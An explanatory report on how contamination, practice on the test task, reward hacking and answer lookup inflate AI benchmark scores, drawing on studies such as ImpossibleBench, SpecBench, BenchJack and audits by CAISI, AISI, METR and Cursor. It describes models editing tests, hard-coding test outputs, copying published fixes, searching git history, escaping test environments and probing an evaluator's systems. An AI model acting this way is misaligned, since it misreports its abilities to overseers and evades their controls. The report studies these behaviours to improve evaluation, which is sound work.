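Singh designed 2,048 programming tasks that nobody can solve by skill. Each task shows an arbitrary key and four possible values, and a private list determines which value belongs to the key. A program inserts the model's choice into a database query or a Python function and runs it on hidden test data. A model that hasn't seen the list can only guess, so it should pass about 25% of the time.

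Singh used Mistral 7B and Gemma 4 31B, which have 7 and 31 billion parameters. For each model and programming language, Singh divided the tasks into two halves and trained one version of the model on the answers to each half. For every task, only one of the two versions was trained on its answer, so differences in difficulty between tasks can't explain the results. Exposure to the answers raised Mistral's accuracy by 3.2 points on the database tasks and 7.2 on the Python tasks, and Gemma's by 10.7 and 4.3 points.

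These gains are modest, given that each answer appeared 64 times in training. If the models either recalled an answer or guessed, they recalled it on only about 4% to 14% of attempts. This may be partly because Singh applied the fine-tuned adjustments at a scale of about 0.28 to 0.44, which presumably weakened them, and used a very random setting for Gemma's database tasks. The experiment is good evidence that exposure can cause passes, but its figures aren't a reliable estimate of the effect of naturally occurring leaks, and Singh doesn't present them as one.

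Rewording the tasks made little difference in Singh's experiment. The gains were still 3.2 to 10.3 points after a paraphrase, and 2.8 to 5.6 points after Singh renamed the tables and data fields. In the MATH experiment, rewording removed the gain entirely. The results probably differed because Singh's reworded tasks kept the key, which was all the models needed to recall the answer, while the MATH models were reciting a text whose beginning had changed. A score that stays high after rewording may therefore still be contaminated.

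### Near-duplicates

Developers commonly try to remove benchmark items from training data by searching for matching text, but this misses reworded versions of the same task. For example, one item in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, asks for a function that flattens a nested list. Spiesberger and colleagues found another function in the training data that does the same thing with different code. They call such a match a semantic duplicate, meaning a training example from which a model can learn enough to solve the test item, and call the resulting leak soft contamination.

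A search of all of Olmo 3's post-training data and a 1% sample of its pretraining data found at least one semantic duplicate for every MBPP item and for 76% of the items from CodeForces, a set of competitive programming problems. Standard filters missed most of these duplicates. The best single filter removed 6.5% of the duplicate pairs for CodeForces, and all the filters together removed 10.9% for CodeForces and 0.6% for MBPP.

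The researchers call their prevalence figures lower bounds because a deeper search would find more matches, but their method could also overcount. It counts an item as duplicated if any of its hundred or more closest matches is judged a duplicate, and the AI model that judged the matches wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of non-duplicates in a hand-checked sample. If errors at that rate were spread evenly, about 99% of items would get at least one false match. A second, stronger model rechecked the accepted pairs, and the 76% figure for CodeForces depends heavily on how well it did so. The MBPP figure is more reliable, since about 40% of that benchmark's closest matches were duplicates.

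The team fine-tuned Olmo 3 on semantic duplicates of half the items in MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning problems told as stories. Accuracy rose from 66% to between 86% and 88%. It rose equally on the half that the model hadn't seen, so the simple formula for inflation can miss much of the effect. Training on exact copies gave almost the same result.

A second experiment used a more natural amount of contamination. The researchers took 10,000 ordinary fine-tuning examples and replaced 500 of them with semantic duplicates, four for each of 125 MuSR items. Three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other 125 items than the same models did after clean fine-tuning. However, the rate of four duplicates per item in 10,000 examples came from MBPP, one of the most heavily duplicated benchmarks, and the researchers found no natural duplicates of MuSR in Olmo 3's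 data. MuSR-like problems also made up 5% of the training mixture. For Olmo 3, more than half of the 11-point gap arose because the cleanly trained model got worse between the fifth and tenth passes through the data.

The effect also varies by benchmark. On ZebraLogic, semantic duplicates hardly helped, and one kind lowered accuracy by more than 8 points. Semantic duplicates of MBPP items raised accuracy on unseen MBPP items by 7 points, but they also raised accuracy on HumanEval, a different Python benchmark, by almost 12 points. The gains therefore look much more like learning to program than memorising a test.

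### From small models to frontier models

The mechanisms in these experiments very probably apply to frontier models too, but the numbers can't be applied directly, partly because frontier models train on far more data. A copy of the MATH test set is about 1.4 million tokens long, so 100 copies made up about 2% of the training data of Schaeffer and colleagues' largest model. Bordt and colleagues cite a figure of 15 trillion tokens for Llama 3 70B, which Meta released in 2024, and 100 copies would be about 0.001% of that. But larger models memorise more from each copy, and popular benchmark questions may appear in many more than 100 places on the web.

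Another reason is that the small models in the MATH experiment could solve almost none of the problems without having seen them. When p₀ is near zero, exposure can raise the score by up to almost the full scale. A frontier model that can already solve nearly every problem in MATH has little to gain from having seen the answers. Contamination can inflate scores most on items that current models would otherwise fail, so it is a bigger worry for a hard new benchmark than for an old one that models have mastered. Schaeffer and colleagues warn that ability and memory would interact at the frontier in ways their experiments couldn't observe.

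Estimates for large models vary. According to Bordt and colleagues, Meta estimated that contamination might have raised Llama 3's scores by up to 8 points on PiQA and 14 points on HellaSwag, two tests of everyday reasoning. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 concluded that contamination had very little effect overall. Developers usually make these estimates by comparing a model's scores on questions that overlap with its training data and questions that don't, so the estimates could be wrong if the overlapping questions are easier or harder than the rest.

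Forgetting should reduce the effect of contamination in large training runs, but there is less evidence for this than there is for small runs. Bordt and colleagues calculated that Llama 3 405B had probably forgotten the first 10% of its training data, and OLMo-7B the first 40%. They based this on how quickly training shrinks the contribution of old updates to the parameters. Their small models forgot faster than this calculation predicted, but they could not test it on a model as large as Llama 3 405B. Forgetting during pretraining also does not protect against a leak in fine-tuning. Experiments by Singh and by Spiesberger and colleagues show that such leaks can matter in models with up to 31 billion parameters.

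### Practising the task without seeing the items

A student who works through old exam papers hasn't seen this year's questions but will probably do better on them. Developers can prepare models in the same way, for instance by training them on many multiple-choice questions. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, called this training on the test task and wrote that it "is not a malpractice".

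The researchers compared 56 models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. For the same pretraining computing power, models trained after November 2023 scored about 7 points higher than older ones on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. The researchers then fine-tuned all the models on the same material, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. Afterwards, they found no significant difference between old and new models. Most of the newer models' apparent advantage seems to have come from training on similar material.

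Leaked items are unlikely to explain newer models' advantage on MMLU. The advantage disappeared when researchers stopped listing the options and instead checked which answer the model assigned the highest probability. The standard versions of ARC and HellaSwag already worked that way, and newer models had no advantage on them until the researchers turned the same questions into MMLU-style multiple choice. If the advantage came from memorised items, changing the format shouldn't have removed it on MMLU or created it on the other two benchmarks.

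Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues treat such practice as acceptable, or at least unavoidable. They compare it to altitude training before the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which the organisers didn't prohibit. They propose giving every model the same practice before comparing them, although this takes computing power and requires suitable data. Another argument for accepting such practice is that if developers can train models on every common kind of task, the models will be useful for those tasks even if they generalise poorly to others. Spiesberger and colleagues accept this as a valid objection to their own concern about soft contamination.

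The opposing view is that people read a benchmark score as evidence of something broader than the benchmark. Spiesberger and colleagues use the term "shallow generalization" for gains that extend to unseen items in the same benchmark but not to related ones. Their MuSR results fit this description, since scores on a similar benchmark of detective stories stayed flat. But that is weak evidence, because the model started close to random guessing on the detective stories. Angulo and colleagues go further and count over-familiar patterns as a type of contamination, arguing that these patterns change what the score measures.

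Both sides can be right, because whether a score is inflated depends on the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. If a model practises on hundreds of MuSR-style stories and then solves 87% of new ones, that score accurately measures its skill at solving that kind of story, but it may be badly inflated as a measure of general reasoning. Practice that doesn't include the test items, their answers or close equivalents is therefore better treated as separate from contamination, even though it can also make a score misleading.

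Practice with the multiple-choice format may even have made MMLU scores more accurate. The benchmark is supposed to test knowledge, and some older models apparently knew answers that they couldn't express by choosing a letter, so their scores were too low. The newer models were better at the format but didn't necessarily know more, so it was a mistake to interpret their lead as a lead in knowledge.

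## What is reward hacking, and how much does it raise a score?

Reward hacking means earning a score without doing the intended work. It requires only a gap between a task's purpose and what its grader checks. A model can find that gap in a task it has never seen, so reward hacking does not depend on leaked items. Published rates range from under 1% to more than 90%, mostly because researchers count different things under different conditions.

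### How training rewards it

Reinforcement learning favours a hack more strongly when honest work succeeds less often. Suppose a model tries to repair programs honestly in 99% of its training attempts and exploits a gap in the tests in the other 1%. If honest attempts pass 20% of the time and the exploit always passes, the average reward is 0.99 × 0.20 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.208.

In a simplified account of the algorithm, how much more or less common a behaviour becomes depends on how far its average reward is above or below the overall average. Honest work is 0.008 below the overall average and the exploit is 0.792 above it, so training makes the exploit more common and honest work slightly rarer. If honest attempts passed 95% of the time, the exploit would be only about 0.05 above the average. Training therefore reinforces hacking most strongly on tasks that the model can't yet do.

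Training can only reinforce a behaviour that occurs at least occasionally, so a few early examples can have a large effect. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) cites two experiments on this. In one, cheating in 1% of the fine-tuning examples made a model prone to severe hacking once reinforcement learning began. In the other, reinforcement learning raised the rate at which models exploited loopholes from 0.6% to 13.9%.

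Models sometimes state in their written reasoning that they have decided to hack the reward. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reproduces reasoning from OpenAI models during training. One model ends its reasoning with "Let's hack" after planning to report success immediately whenever the input is empty.

### Why the model need not have seen the item

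Hacking in evaluations can come from habits learned in training. *Background*, part of a review by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, points to another source. Models are increasingly good at solving problems, which includes finding loopholes nobody has shown them. The risk is greatest when the model works as an agent that can run code or use the internet, because it can then reach things the designers never meant it to touch.

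Reward hacking exploits the grader, so the model doesn't need to remember the test item. A student who can change the marks in the teacher's gradebook doesn't need a leaked answer key for that exam, or any knowledge of the questions.

The clearest evidence of reward hacking comes from *ImpossibleBench*, the experiment with deliberately wrong tests mentioned earlier. Its items have no correct solution, so a model can't pass by having seen one in training.

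Replacing a benchmark's items with new, secret ones doesn't protect it from reward hacking if the old grader stays in place. A single flaw in a shared grader can affect every item at once, whereas a leaked answer helps mainly with its own item.

### What CAISI found in its own logs

In late 2025 CAISI searched the records of its past evaluations for cheating. An AI tool flagged suspicious runs, and people confirmed every case of successful cheating that CAISI reported. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman define cheating as exploiting a gap between what the evaluators intended a task to measure and how they implemented it, in a way that undermines the measurement. This definition applies whether or not the model broke a stated rule or realised that its solution was unwelcome.

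One classification divides cheating into two categories. In grader gaming, a model exploits a gap in the automated scoring to pass without doing the intended work. In solution contamination, it obtains information that improperly reveals the solution, for instance by searching the web during the test. This second category is disputed, and a plainer name for it is answer lookup.

| Benchmark | Category | Example | Runs that succeeded by cheating (lower bound) |
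|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench, internal version | Grader gaming | Crashing a server without using the intended vulnerability | 4.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Grader gaming | Disabling a check in the code | 0.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Solution contamination | Reading a newer version of the software | 0.1% |
| Cybench | Solution contamination | Finding a published walkthrough | 0.3% |

CVE-Bench asks a model to attack a server through a specific, publicly known vulnerability. The grader only checks whether the attack had the required effect, such as making the server stop responding. CAISI describes a run in which GPT-4o overwhelmed the server with data instead of exploiting the vulnerability. Several models found loopholes in the same few tasks, which suggests that the high rate of reward hacking on this benchmark had more to do with those tasks than with any one model.

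The tool may have missed some cases of reward hacking, so the percentages are lower bounds on how often it occurred. Scores may be inflated by less than these percentages, though, because a model might have solved some of the same tasks properly if the loophole had been closed.

These figures also pool several models. On SWE-bench Verified, all five detected cases of successful grader gaming came from o4-mini, which attempted 498 tasks. Those cases make up 1% of its tasks, five times the pooled rate, so they could have raised its score by at most 1 percentage point. CAISI found no successful grader gaming by GPT-5, o3 or Claude Opus 4 on this benchmark.

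Attempts at reward hacking were much more common than successes. Cybench items require the model to find a secret string, known as a flag, by breaking into a system or examining files. All 14 models that CAISI checked tried to guess a flag on at least one task, and some did so on most of their attempts, but no guess was right. On SWE-bench Verified, five models edited the test files at least once, and o4-mini did so eight times. These edits had no effect on scores because the scoring system restores the original files before grading.

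Many people would consider guessing a flag a harmless last resort, but editing a test to change the expected result is hard to excuse. The number of reward hacking attempts an evaluator reports therefore depends on which behaviors they count.

### From a loophole to a higher score

A gap in a grader raises a score only if a model tries to exploit it, succeeds, and would otherwise have failed. This can be written as a product:

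inflation = g × t × w × f

Here g is the share of items that a model could pass by gaming the grader, and t is the share of those items on which it tries to. Then w is the share of those attempts that succeed, and f is the share of those successes that are on items the model would have failed without the exploit.

Suppose 700 of the 1,000 items in the invented benchmark have a flaw in the grader that the model could exploit. The model tries to do so on a fifth of them, or 140 items, and succeeds on half, which gives it 70 passes. It could have solved 30 of those 70 items anyway, so gaming adds 40 passes. This raises the score by only 4 percentage points, even though 70% of the benchmark was open to gaming.

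Here, "gameability" means g, "propensity" means t, and "effect" means the whole product. A finding about one of them is, by itself, only weak evidence about the others.

Researchers don't all count reward hacking the same way. *OWE-Bench* (2026), an engineering benchmark, counts an exploit attempt only if the agent acts and its commands show the purpose, even if the agent later reversed the attempt or the system blocked it. It records ambiguous cases and false claims of success separately. *Incident-Arena* (2026) has an AI judge give each run a suspicion score between 0 and 1. A score of at least 0.3 counts as an attempt and at least 0.85 as an exploit, and an exploit counts as successful only if the agent also passes the task. The same runs can therefore produce quite different rates of reward hacking, depending on whether the rate counts attempts, exploits or successful exploits.

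### Can a model game the benchmark?

In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether benchmarks can be gamed. They built BenchJack, which directs a coding agent to attack a benchmark. The agent first maps how the benchmark runs and scores its items, then searches for known types of flaw, and finally builds a working exploit that aims for the highest possible score without solving any items. The exploit must go through the official evaluation procedure and use only information and actions available to a model taking the test.

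BenchJack reported 219 separate flaws in ten popular agent benchmarks, which cover programming, web browsing, desktop use and other work. Its exploits got near-perfect scores on nine of the ten without solving a single task. The exception was AgentBench, where the varied tasks limited the exploit to one part of the benchmark.

The number of flaws matters less than how much of the benchmark they affect. Most affected either a single item or the entire benchmark. A benchmark with minor flaws in 50 items may be more reliable than one with a single flaw in the system that scores every item. In the most damaging cases, either the model shared an environment with the grader and could interfere with the grading, or the grader relied on results that the model could alter.

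Patching the benchmarks worked only where their basic design was sound. A coding agent patched each benchmark, and almost all the original exploits stopped working, but BenchJack found new ones when it attacked the patched versions. The patches reduced the share of gameable items by more than half on only four benchmarks. Repeated rounds of attack and repair brought the share below 10% on those four, and to zero on two of them, WebArena and OSWorld. Wang and colleagues conclude that the others need a redesign, because no code patch can separate a model from a grader that runs in the same place.

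These results don't mean that the published scores on these benchmarks came from hacking. BenchJack was told to cheat and could study each benchmark's code at length. A model taking a test is normally told to do the task, and it has limited time and much less information about the grader.

A benchmark can be open to reward hacking without the tested models exploiting it. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), on two models from the company Poolside, used four agentic benchmarks whose official versions were all open to some form of hacking. A review by an AI judge and by people found no significant reward hacking in the models' runs. This is only modest evidence about the models' tendency to hack, because Poolside had already closed one of the two routes it was looking for, and its judge was designed to detect those specific strategies.

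### How often do models try?

*ImpossibleBench* measures models' propensity to cheat, or more exactly how often they try and succeed, when they have no honest way to pass. The researchers altered tests from two coding benchmarks, SWE-bench and LiveCodeBench, so that each item had either one wrong expected value or two tests that contradicted each other. For the SWE-bench items, they checked that neither the original fix nor an unchanged program could pass. They told the models to follow the written task description over the tests, so every pass counted as cheating.

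GPT-5, the best performer on the original benchmarks among the models in the experiment, had very different rates from one setting to the next:

| Items | Alteration | Instructions | GPT-5's cheating rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | Contradictory tests | Looser | 92% |
| SWE-bench | One wrong value | Strict | 76% |
| SWE-bench | Contradictory tests | Looser | 66% |
| SWE-bench | Contradictory tests | Strict | 54% |
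| LiveCodeBench | One wrong value | Strict | 2.9% |
| LiveCodeBench | Contradictory tests | Strict | 1% |

The strict instructions told the model to stop and explain the problem if it found a faulty test. The looser ones told it to write the function and leave the tests alone. On LiveCodeBench, the choice of instructions accounted for almost all of the difference between a model that nearly always cheated and one that nearly never did, but it had no statistically significant effect on scores on the original items. It affected cheating much less on SWE-bench.

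These rates are far above any that CAISI found on the ordinary version of SWE-bench Verified, where it detected no successful gaming by GPT-5 in 498 tasks. Much of the difference is explained by the test conditions. *ImpossibleBench* made the tasks impossible to pass honestly, let models read and edit the tests, and allowed up to ten submissions with feedback after each failure. On the SWE-bench items with contradictory tests, the Claude models cheated mainly by editing the tests, which would not have raised their scores on a benchmark that restores the tests before grading. Hiding the tests cut cheating almost to zero, though the models also did worse on the original items.

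In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported on cheating under more ordinary conditions, in cybersecurity evaluations where models have to find a hidden flag while staying within set rules. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as taking a shortcut to the goal that is outside the task's scope or forbidden by the rules. Every model AISI tested sometimes attempted this. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) gives rates from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, over 475 runs per model.

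Constantin's headline overstates the evidence, because AISI counted attempts to cheat, which occurred in roughly one run in ten. AISI checks transcripts by hand before it publishes capability results, and to its knowledge no successful cheating remains in them, so the attempts had no known effect on the published scores. The attempt rates are lower bounds, since the AI monitor can miss cases.

In one incident, AISI had misconfigured a task so that nobody could solve it. The model went as far as writing and running code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems, which set off a security alert. The attempt did no damage and would have added nothing to an estimate of score inflation, but it is important evidence about the model's behaviour.

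Another way to measure propensity is to plant loopholes. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) adds them to 89 coding tasks so that software automatically records when a model exploits one. This avoids relying on a judge's opinion of a transcript, but the measured rate applies to the planted loopholes, which may be easier or harder to notice than accidental ones.

The most recent comparison comes from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI safety company Gray Swan launched publicly in December 2026. For 20 models, it reports how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated at a rate of 0.8% and Gemini 4 Neon at 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figure for Gemini 3.8 Flash as 62.8%.

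The rates vary widely, which contradicts any general claim that current models all hack or that none do. Among Google's models alone, they differ by a factor of almost eight. But each rate is an average over 25 scenarios and can obscure large differences between them. A rate of 0.8% could mean that a model cheats in a fifth of its runs on one scenario and never on the other 24. Its rate on a benchmark would then depend heavily on whether the items resembled that one scenario.

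Gray Swan's definition is also broad. Faisal describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared storage area and deleted a large file that another team was still using. This fits the idea of meeting a target while ignoring its purpose, and it is a serious failure in an agent that people rely on. But many benchmarks have no other team's files to delete, so this tendency would not affect their scores.

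### How many points does it add?

In *SpecBench*, Zhao and colleagues tried to measure the effect of reward hacking. They gave coding agents 30 programming tasks, ranging from a program that reads a common data format to a complete operating-system kernel. The agents could see one set of tests, which checked each required feature separately, and could run it as often as they liked. A second set, which the agents never saw, checked the same features in combination. For a database, one visible test might join two tables and another might group rows, while a hidden test would require both in a single query.

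The researchers define the reward hacking gap as:

Δ = visible pass rate − held-out pass rate

Nearly all the agents passed almost all the visible tests, but their results on the held-out tests varied widely. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had average gaps of roughly 43 to 48 points between its visible and held-out scores. Larger programs tended to have larger gaps. The 90th-percentile gap rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference solution, although length was only a rough predictor of the gap.

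In one clear case of gaming, an agent had to write a compiler, which translates source code into a form that a computer can execute. The agent first wrote a real compiler, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. Later in the same run, it submitted a program that recognised the visible test inputs and returned stored outputs. This program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones, but the search procedure kept it because it selected versions by their visible score.

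The gap for this submission is 97 points. Without the exploit, the run would presumably have kept the real compiler and scored 53%, so the exploit added about 44 points to the visible score. Even in this extreme case, the gap is more than twice that increase.

Most of the gaps arose because the parts of a program each worked alone but failed in combination. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out tests, because the agent had built each feature separately. Zhao and colleagues say that this case was not deliberate reward hacking, and they found deliberate exploits to be rare.

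They argue that the gap should still be zero for a genuine solution, because the held-out tests add no new requirements and the reference programs pass both sets. That is true of a complete solution, but an honest, imperfect one can have a large gap. Suppose each feature of a program works in 90% of the situations in which someone might use it, and the visible tests cover only situations where it works, so the visible score is 100%. If the features' faults are independent, a held-out test that needs three features to work together will pass only about 73% of the time (0.9³ ≈ 0.73). This produces a gap of about 27 points without any reward hacking.

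The gap is better treated as a measure of how far the visible tests overstate the program's quality, which is useful to know before deploying it. The gap is usually much too high as an estimate of how many points deliberate gaming adds.

More capable models have smaller gaps in *SpecBench*, but in *ImpossibleBench* they generally cheat more, although the newer Claude models cheat less than an older one. AISI found no clear trend. The *SpecBench* and *ImpossibleBench* results are compatible if the *SpecBench* gap mainly reflects whether a model can make the parts of a large program work together. That gap should then shrink as models get better at programming, whether or not they become more willing to exploit loopholes.

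A case from the evaluator METR shows a large effect on an actual result. METR measures the length of the software tasks that a model can complete, using the time that a human expert would need. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than for any other public model it had tested with the same type of harness, and the time horizon depended on how it counted those runs:

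| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Outside the reliable range |

The largest estimate is about 24 times the smallest. One reason is that the estimates depend on a small number of very long tasks. When METR discarded the cheating attempts, it had no data left for several of those tasks.

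METR's standard method counts every reward-hacked attempt as a failure, which can also bias the result. If GPT-5.6 Sol could have completed some of those tasks properly, 11.3 hours is too low. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model's abilities were not far beyond those of other leading models.

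### Why these rates cannot be subtracted from other scores

A model's benchmark score can't be corrected by subtracting its published rate of reward hacking. For example, subtracting a cheating rate of 62.8% in Gray Swan's scenarios from a benchmark score of 80% gives 17.2%, which is meaningless. The benchmark may lack the kinds of loophole that the scenarios contain. The model's attempts to cheat on the benchmark may fail, as most of those in CAISI's logs did. The model may also be able to solve many of the items it cheats on without cheating.

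A low rate can mislead in the same way. Hacking could add more than 0.8 points to GPT-6.2 Astra's score on another benchmark, even though its measured rate was 0.8%. GPT-5's rate rose from 1% to 92% on the same kind of item when the instructions changed, and METR also believes that the wording of prompts and tasks can influence how often a model cheats. Hacking that was rare in Gray Swan's scenarios could be more common on a benchmark with looser instructions and more accessible tests.

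Subtracting BenchJack's results from reported scores wouldn't work either, because it would reduce every score on nine benchmarks to about zero, even for models that never tried to cheat. The *SpecBench* gap is the difference between an agent's scores on tests it could see and tests it couldn't. Many benchmarks hide their tests from the start, so their scores correspond more closely to the lower of those two numbers, and subtracting the gap would correct for an advantage the model never had.

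If reviewers found every gaming attempt in the run that produced a score, the attempt rate is an upper limit on how much gaming inflated that score, because a model can't pass an item by gaming the grader without attempting to. Suppose a model attempts to game 20 of the 500 items in a test. Gaming then added at most 4 percentage points. If 12 of the attempts succeeded, the limit falls to 2.4 points. If the model solves 7 of those 12 items once the loophole is closed, only the other 5 passes depended on gaming, so the inflation was 1 point.

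## Is looking up the answer during a test contamination or reward hacking?

Suppose the leap-year bug in the earlier coding item came from a real project, and a programmer fixed it years ago. It would be answer lookup if a model taking the test found that old fix in the project's records and copied it without working out what was wrong. The copied code is correct, so it passes the unit tests.

Looking up the answer during a test resembles both contamination, because the answer leaked, and reward hacking, because the model took a shortcut to the score. CAISI calls it solution contamination, and Angulo and colleagues call it acquired contamination. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, a post from the code-editor company Cursor, Jain calls it reward hacking but also uses "runtime contamination". Both labels are defensible, but it is most useful to count lookup separately,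 because its remedy differs from the remedies for recalling a leaked answer and for gaming a grader.

### The case for each label

Angulo and colleagues classify an act by whether it gives the model information about the answer or changes what the grader does with an answer that is already fixed. By this test, copying an old fix is contamination and disabling a test is grader gaming. Motive doesn't affect the classification, so obtaining the answer is contamination whether the model searched for it or found it by accident.

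Acquired contamination differs from the four training-side types because it is a property of a single run, not of the benchmark. A benchmark's creators can't promise that a model won't look up answers in someone else's run, since that depends on what the harness lets the model reach and on what the model does. The answer may be in the test environment or on the open web, or the model may have to break out of the environment to get it. CAISI discovered an example of the simplest case, in which agents found the solution to a Cybench task in a configuration file where someone had accidentally left it.

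The argument for using "reward hacking" more broadly is that a model that copies a published fix, like one that games the grader, gets the score without doing the work the test was designed to measure. NIST, the US standards institute that houses CAISI, writes that an evaluation's tasks and scoring functions must both capture the evaluator's intent. On this view, an exposed answer is a gap in the task, just as a weak test is a gap in the grader. CAISI classes both copying answers and gaming the grader as cheating. The *leaderboard integrity update* for Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks for agents, defines reward hacking as exploiting a loophole to pass without showing the relevant capability, and it names online solutions as the most common loophole.

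Like grader gaming, lookup can be affected by instructions, whereas no wording in a test can change what was in a model's training data. Jain's team saw more lookup attempts when it told a model to keep working without stopping. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, by Adams, Patankar and Martin at Poolside, the company behind the Laguna models, describes adding a sentence to the task to forbid copying solutions. This reduced the behaviour but did not end it.

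The main argument against calling lookup reward hacking is that the grader makes no mistake. The copied fix repairs the bug, so a stricter grader would accept it too. A tester who hears "reward hacking" and tries to improve the unit tests will have wasted the effort.

Some runs contain both lookup and gaming. Jain describes an agent that got hold of hidden test files and then hard-coded the exact error message the tests checked for. Getting the files was lookup, and writing code to fit them was gaming. The two also occurred together in July 2026, when OpenAI models under evaluation broke out of their test environment and into outside systems, in an incident involving the company Hugging Face. The deciding question applies to each act separately, so runs like these need two entries in the record.

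It can also be hard to tell whether lookup was possible. Angulo and colleagues had two outside coders check whether published evaluations reported any controls against acquired contamination. The coders still disagreed on 18 documents after the rules were clarified. For 10 of them, they disagreed about whether the category applied, which depends on whether the model could access outside information during the test.

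### Cursor's audit of SWE-bench Pro

Like SWE-bench Verified, Scale AI's SWE-bench Pro takes its items from real bugs in public projects. Jain's team gave an AI auditor the records of 731 runs by Opus 4.8 Max (Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest effort setting). They showed the auditor the problem and everything the model did, but not whether the run had passed. The auditor judged that the model had retrieved the known fix in 63% of the successful runs.

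The model looked up answers in two main ways. In 57% of all runs, it found the accepted change or the corrected file on the public web and reproduced it almost word for word. In 9% of all runs, it searched the git history, which is the record of every change to a project. In the copies that Cursor used, this history included the bug fix.

Cursor then closed both routes. It removed the history before each run and cut off the network, apart from an approved list of sites that distribute software packages. The score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, a drop of 14.1 points. If the 87.1% describes the same 731 runs that the auditor read, the counts are roughly these:

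| Outcome | Runs | Share of 731 |
|---|---|---|
| Passed after retrieving the fix | 401 | 55% |
| Passed without retrieving it | 236 | 32% |
| Failed | 94 | 13% |
| Passed in the sealed rerun | 534 | 73% |

The sealed score was 73%, but it would have been about 32% if the model had needed the fix every time it retrieved one. If the 236 unaided passes all passed again and the 94 failures all failed again, then 298 of the sealed passes (534 − 236) came from the 401 items on which the model had retrieved the fix. On that assumption, the model solved about three quarters of those items without retrieving the fix, so retrieval changed the result on only about one in four.

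Models vary between runs, so the supposition can't be exactly right. But even if the sealed rerun had passed all 236 items first passed unaided and all 94 first failed, which is very unlikely, it would still have to have passed 204 of the 401 retrieved items, just over half. How often a model uses a shortcut is therefore a poor guide to how much the shortcut inflates its score.

One of Jain's examples suggests why a capable model might look up a fix it could have written. On an item from SWE-bench Multilingual, a related benchmark, an agent tried to reproduce a bug from 2019 using the copy of the program installed in the test environment. That copy was newer than the fix, so the bug didn't appear. The agent inferred that someone had already solved the problem and went looking for the solution.

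The 14.1-point drop is only an estimate of the inflation from lookup, and it could be too high or too low. Sealing the environment also removes legitimate help, such as documentation and the source code of other packages, so some of the lost passes may not have come from looking up the answer. The seal may also have been incomplete, which would make the estimate too low. CAISI caught OpenAI's o3 using a package manager to install the latest version of a library and then reading the corrected code, and Cursor's approved list left package sites open. Jain describes the network control as "best-effort". Even in a sealed environment, a model can reproduce a fix from its training data, so 73.0% doesn't measure programming ability alone.

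Cursor has a commercial interest in the results because it sells its own model, Composer 2.5, which competes with Anthropic's, and recommends private benchmarks such as its own CursorBench. But the company probably wasn't trying to embarrass its rivals, since it published the audit's worst result, which was for Composer 2.5. The model fell by 20.7 points on SWE-bench Pro, from 74.7% to 54.0%. On SWE-bench Multilingual, it dropped from ninth place to last among the 18 model configurations that Jain lists.

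Sealing the harness had a large effect on comparisons between models. On SWE-bench Multilingual, with both models at their highest effort setting, Opus 4.8 led the older Opus 4.6 by 14.8 points in the ordinary harness but by 6.0 points in the sealed one, so about 60% of the apparent progress disappeared. GPT-5.5, also a recent model, lost only 3.4 points in the sealed harness at its highest listed setting.

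### Poolside's sudden jump

A developer can also unintentionally train a model to look up answers. Adams and colleagues found that during a training run, the SWE-bench Pro score of Poolside's model Laguna M.1 had risen by 20% over a weekend, to about 64%. That would have put it at the top of the leaderboard, above much bigger models. The team became suspicious because its scores on other benchmarks had not jumped. They found that the task environments contained git history from after the fix, and the model was searching it for the reference solutions.

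The run used reinforcement learning, so a copied fix that passed the tests could earn as much reward as an original one. In this respect, Poolside's case is reward hacking in the oldest sense of the term, even though nobody tampered with a grader. Adams and colleagues give no score for the same version of the model tested with the history removed, so readers cannot tell from their account how much of the 64% depended on lookup.

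Removing the history was easy, but agents then went to GitHub, which hosts most of these projects, and tried to download the project again. When the team blocked GitHub, the agents tried web archives, another code-hosting site and package registries, with mixed success. The block also caused problems, because parts of the test software needed GitHub to install packages and programmers have good reasons to read other projects' code there.

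Some searches were hard to classify. For a Terminal-Bench task about rendering an image, one agent found a small published program that solved a similar problem and used it as inspiration, without copying it directly. Adams and colleagues don't think anyone can dismiss this as cheating, since relating a new problem to a solved one is a central skill in software engineering. One way to draw the line is CAISI's definition, which counts information as improper if it goes beyond what the evaluators intended and what would be available in the real situation that the test imitates. A programmer facing a new bug could read a similar program, for example, but the published fix for that bug wouldn't exist yet.

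### Benchmark answers on the web

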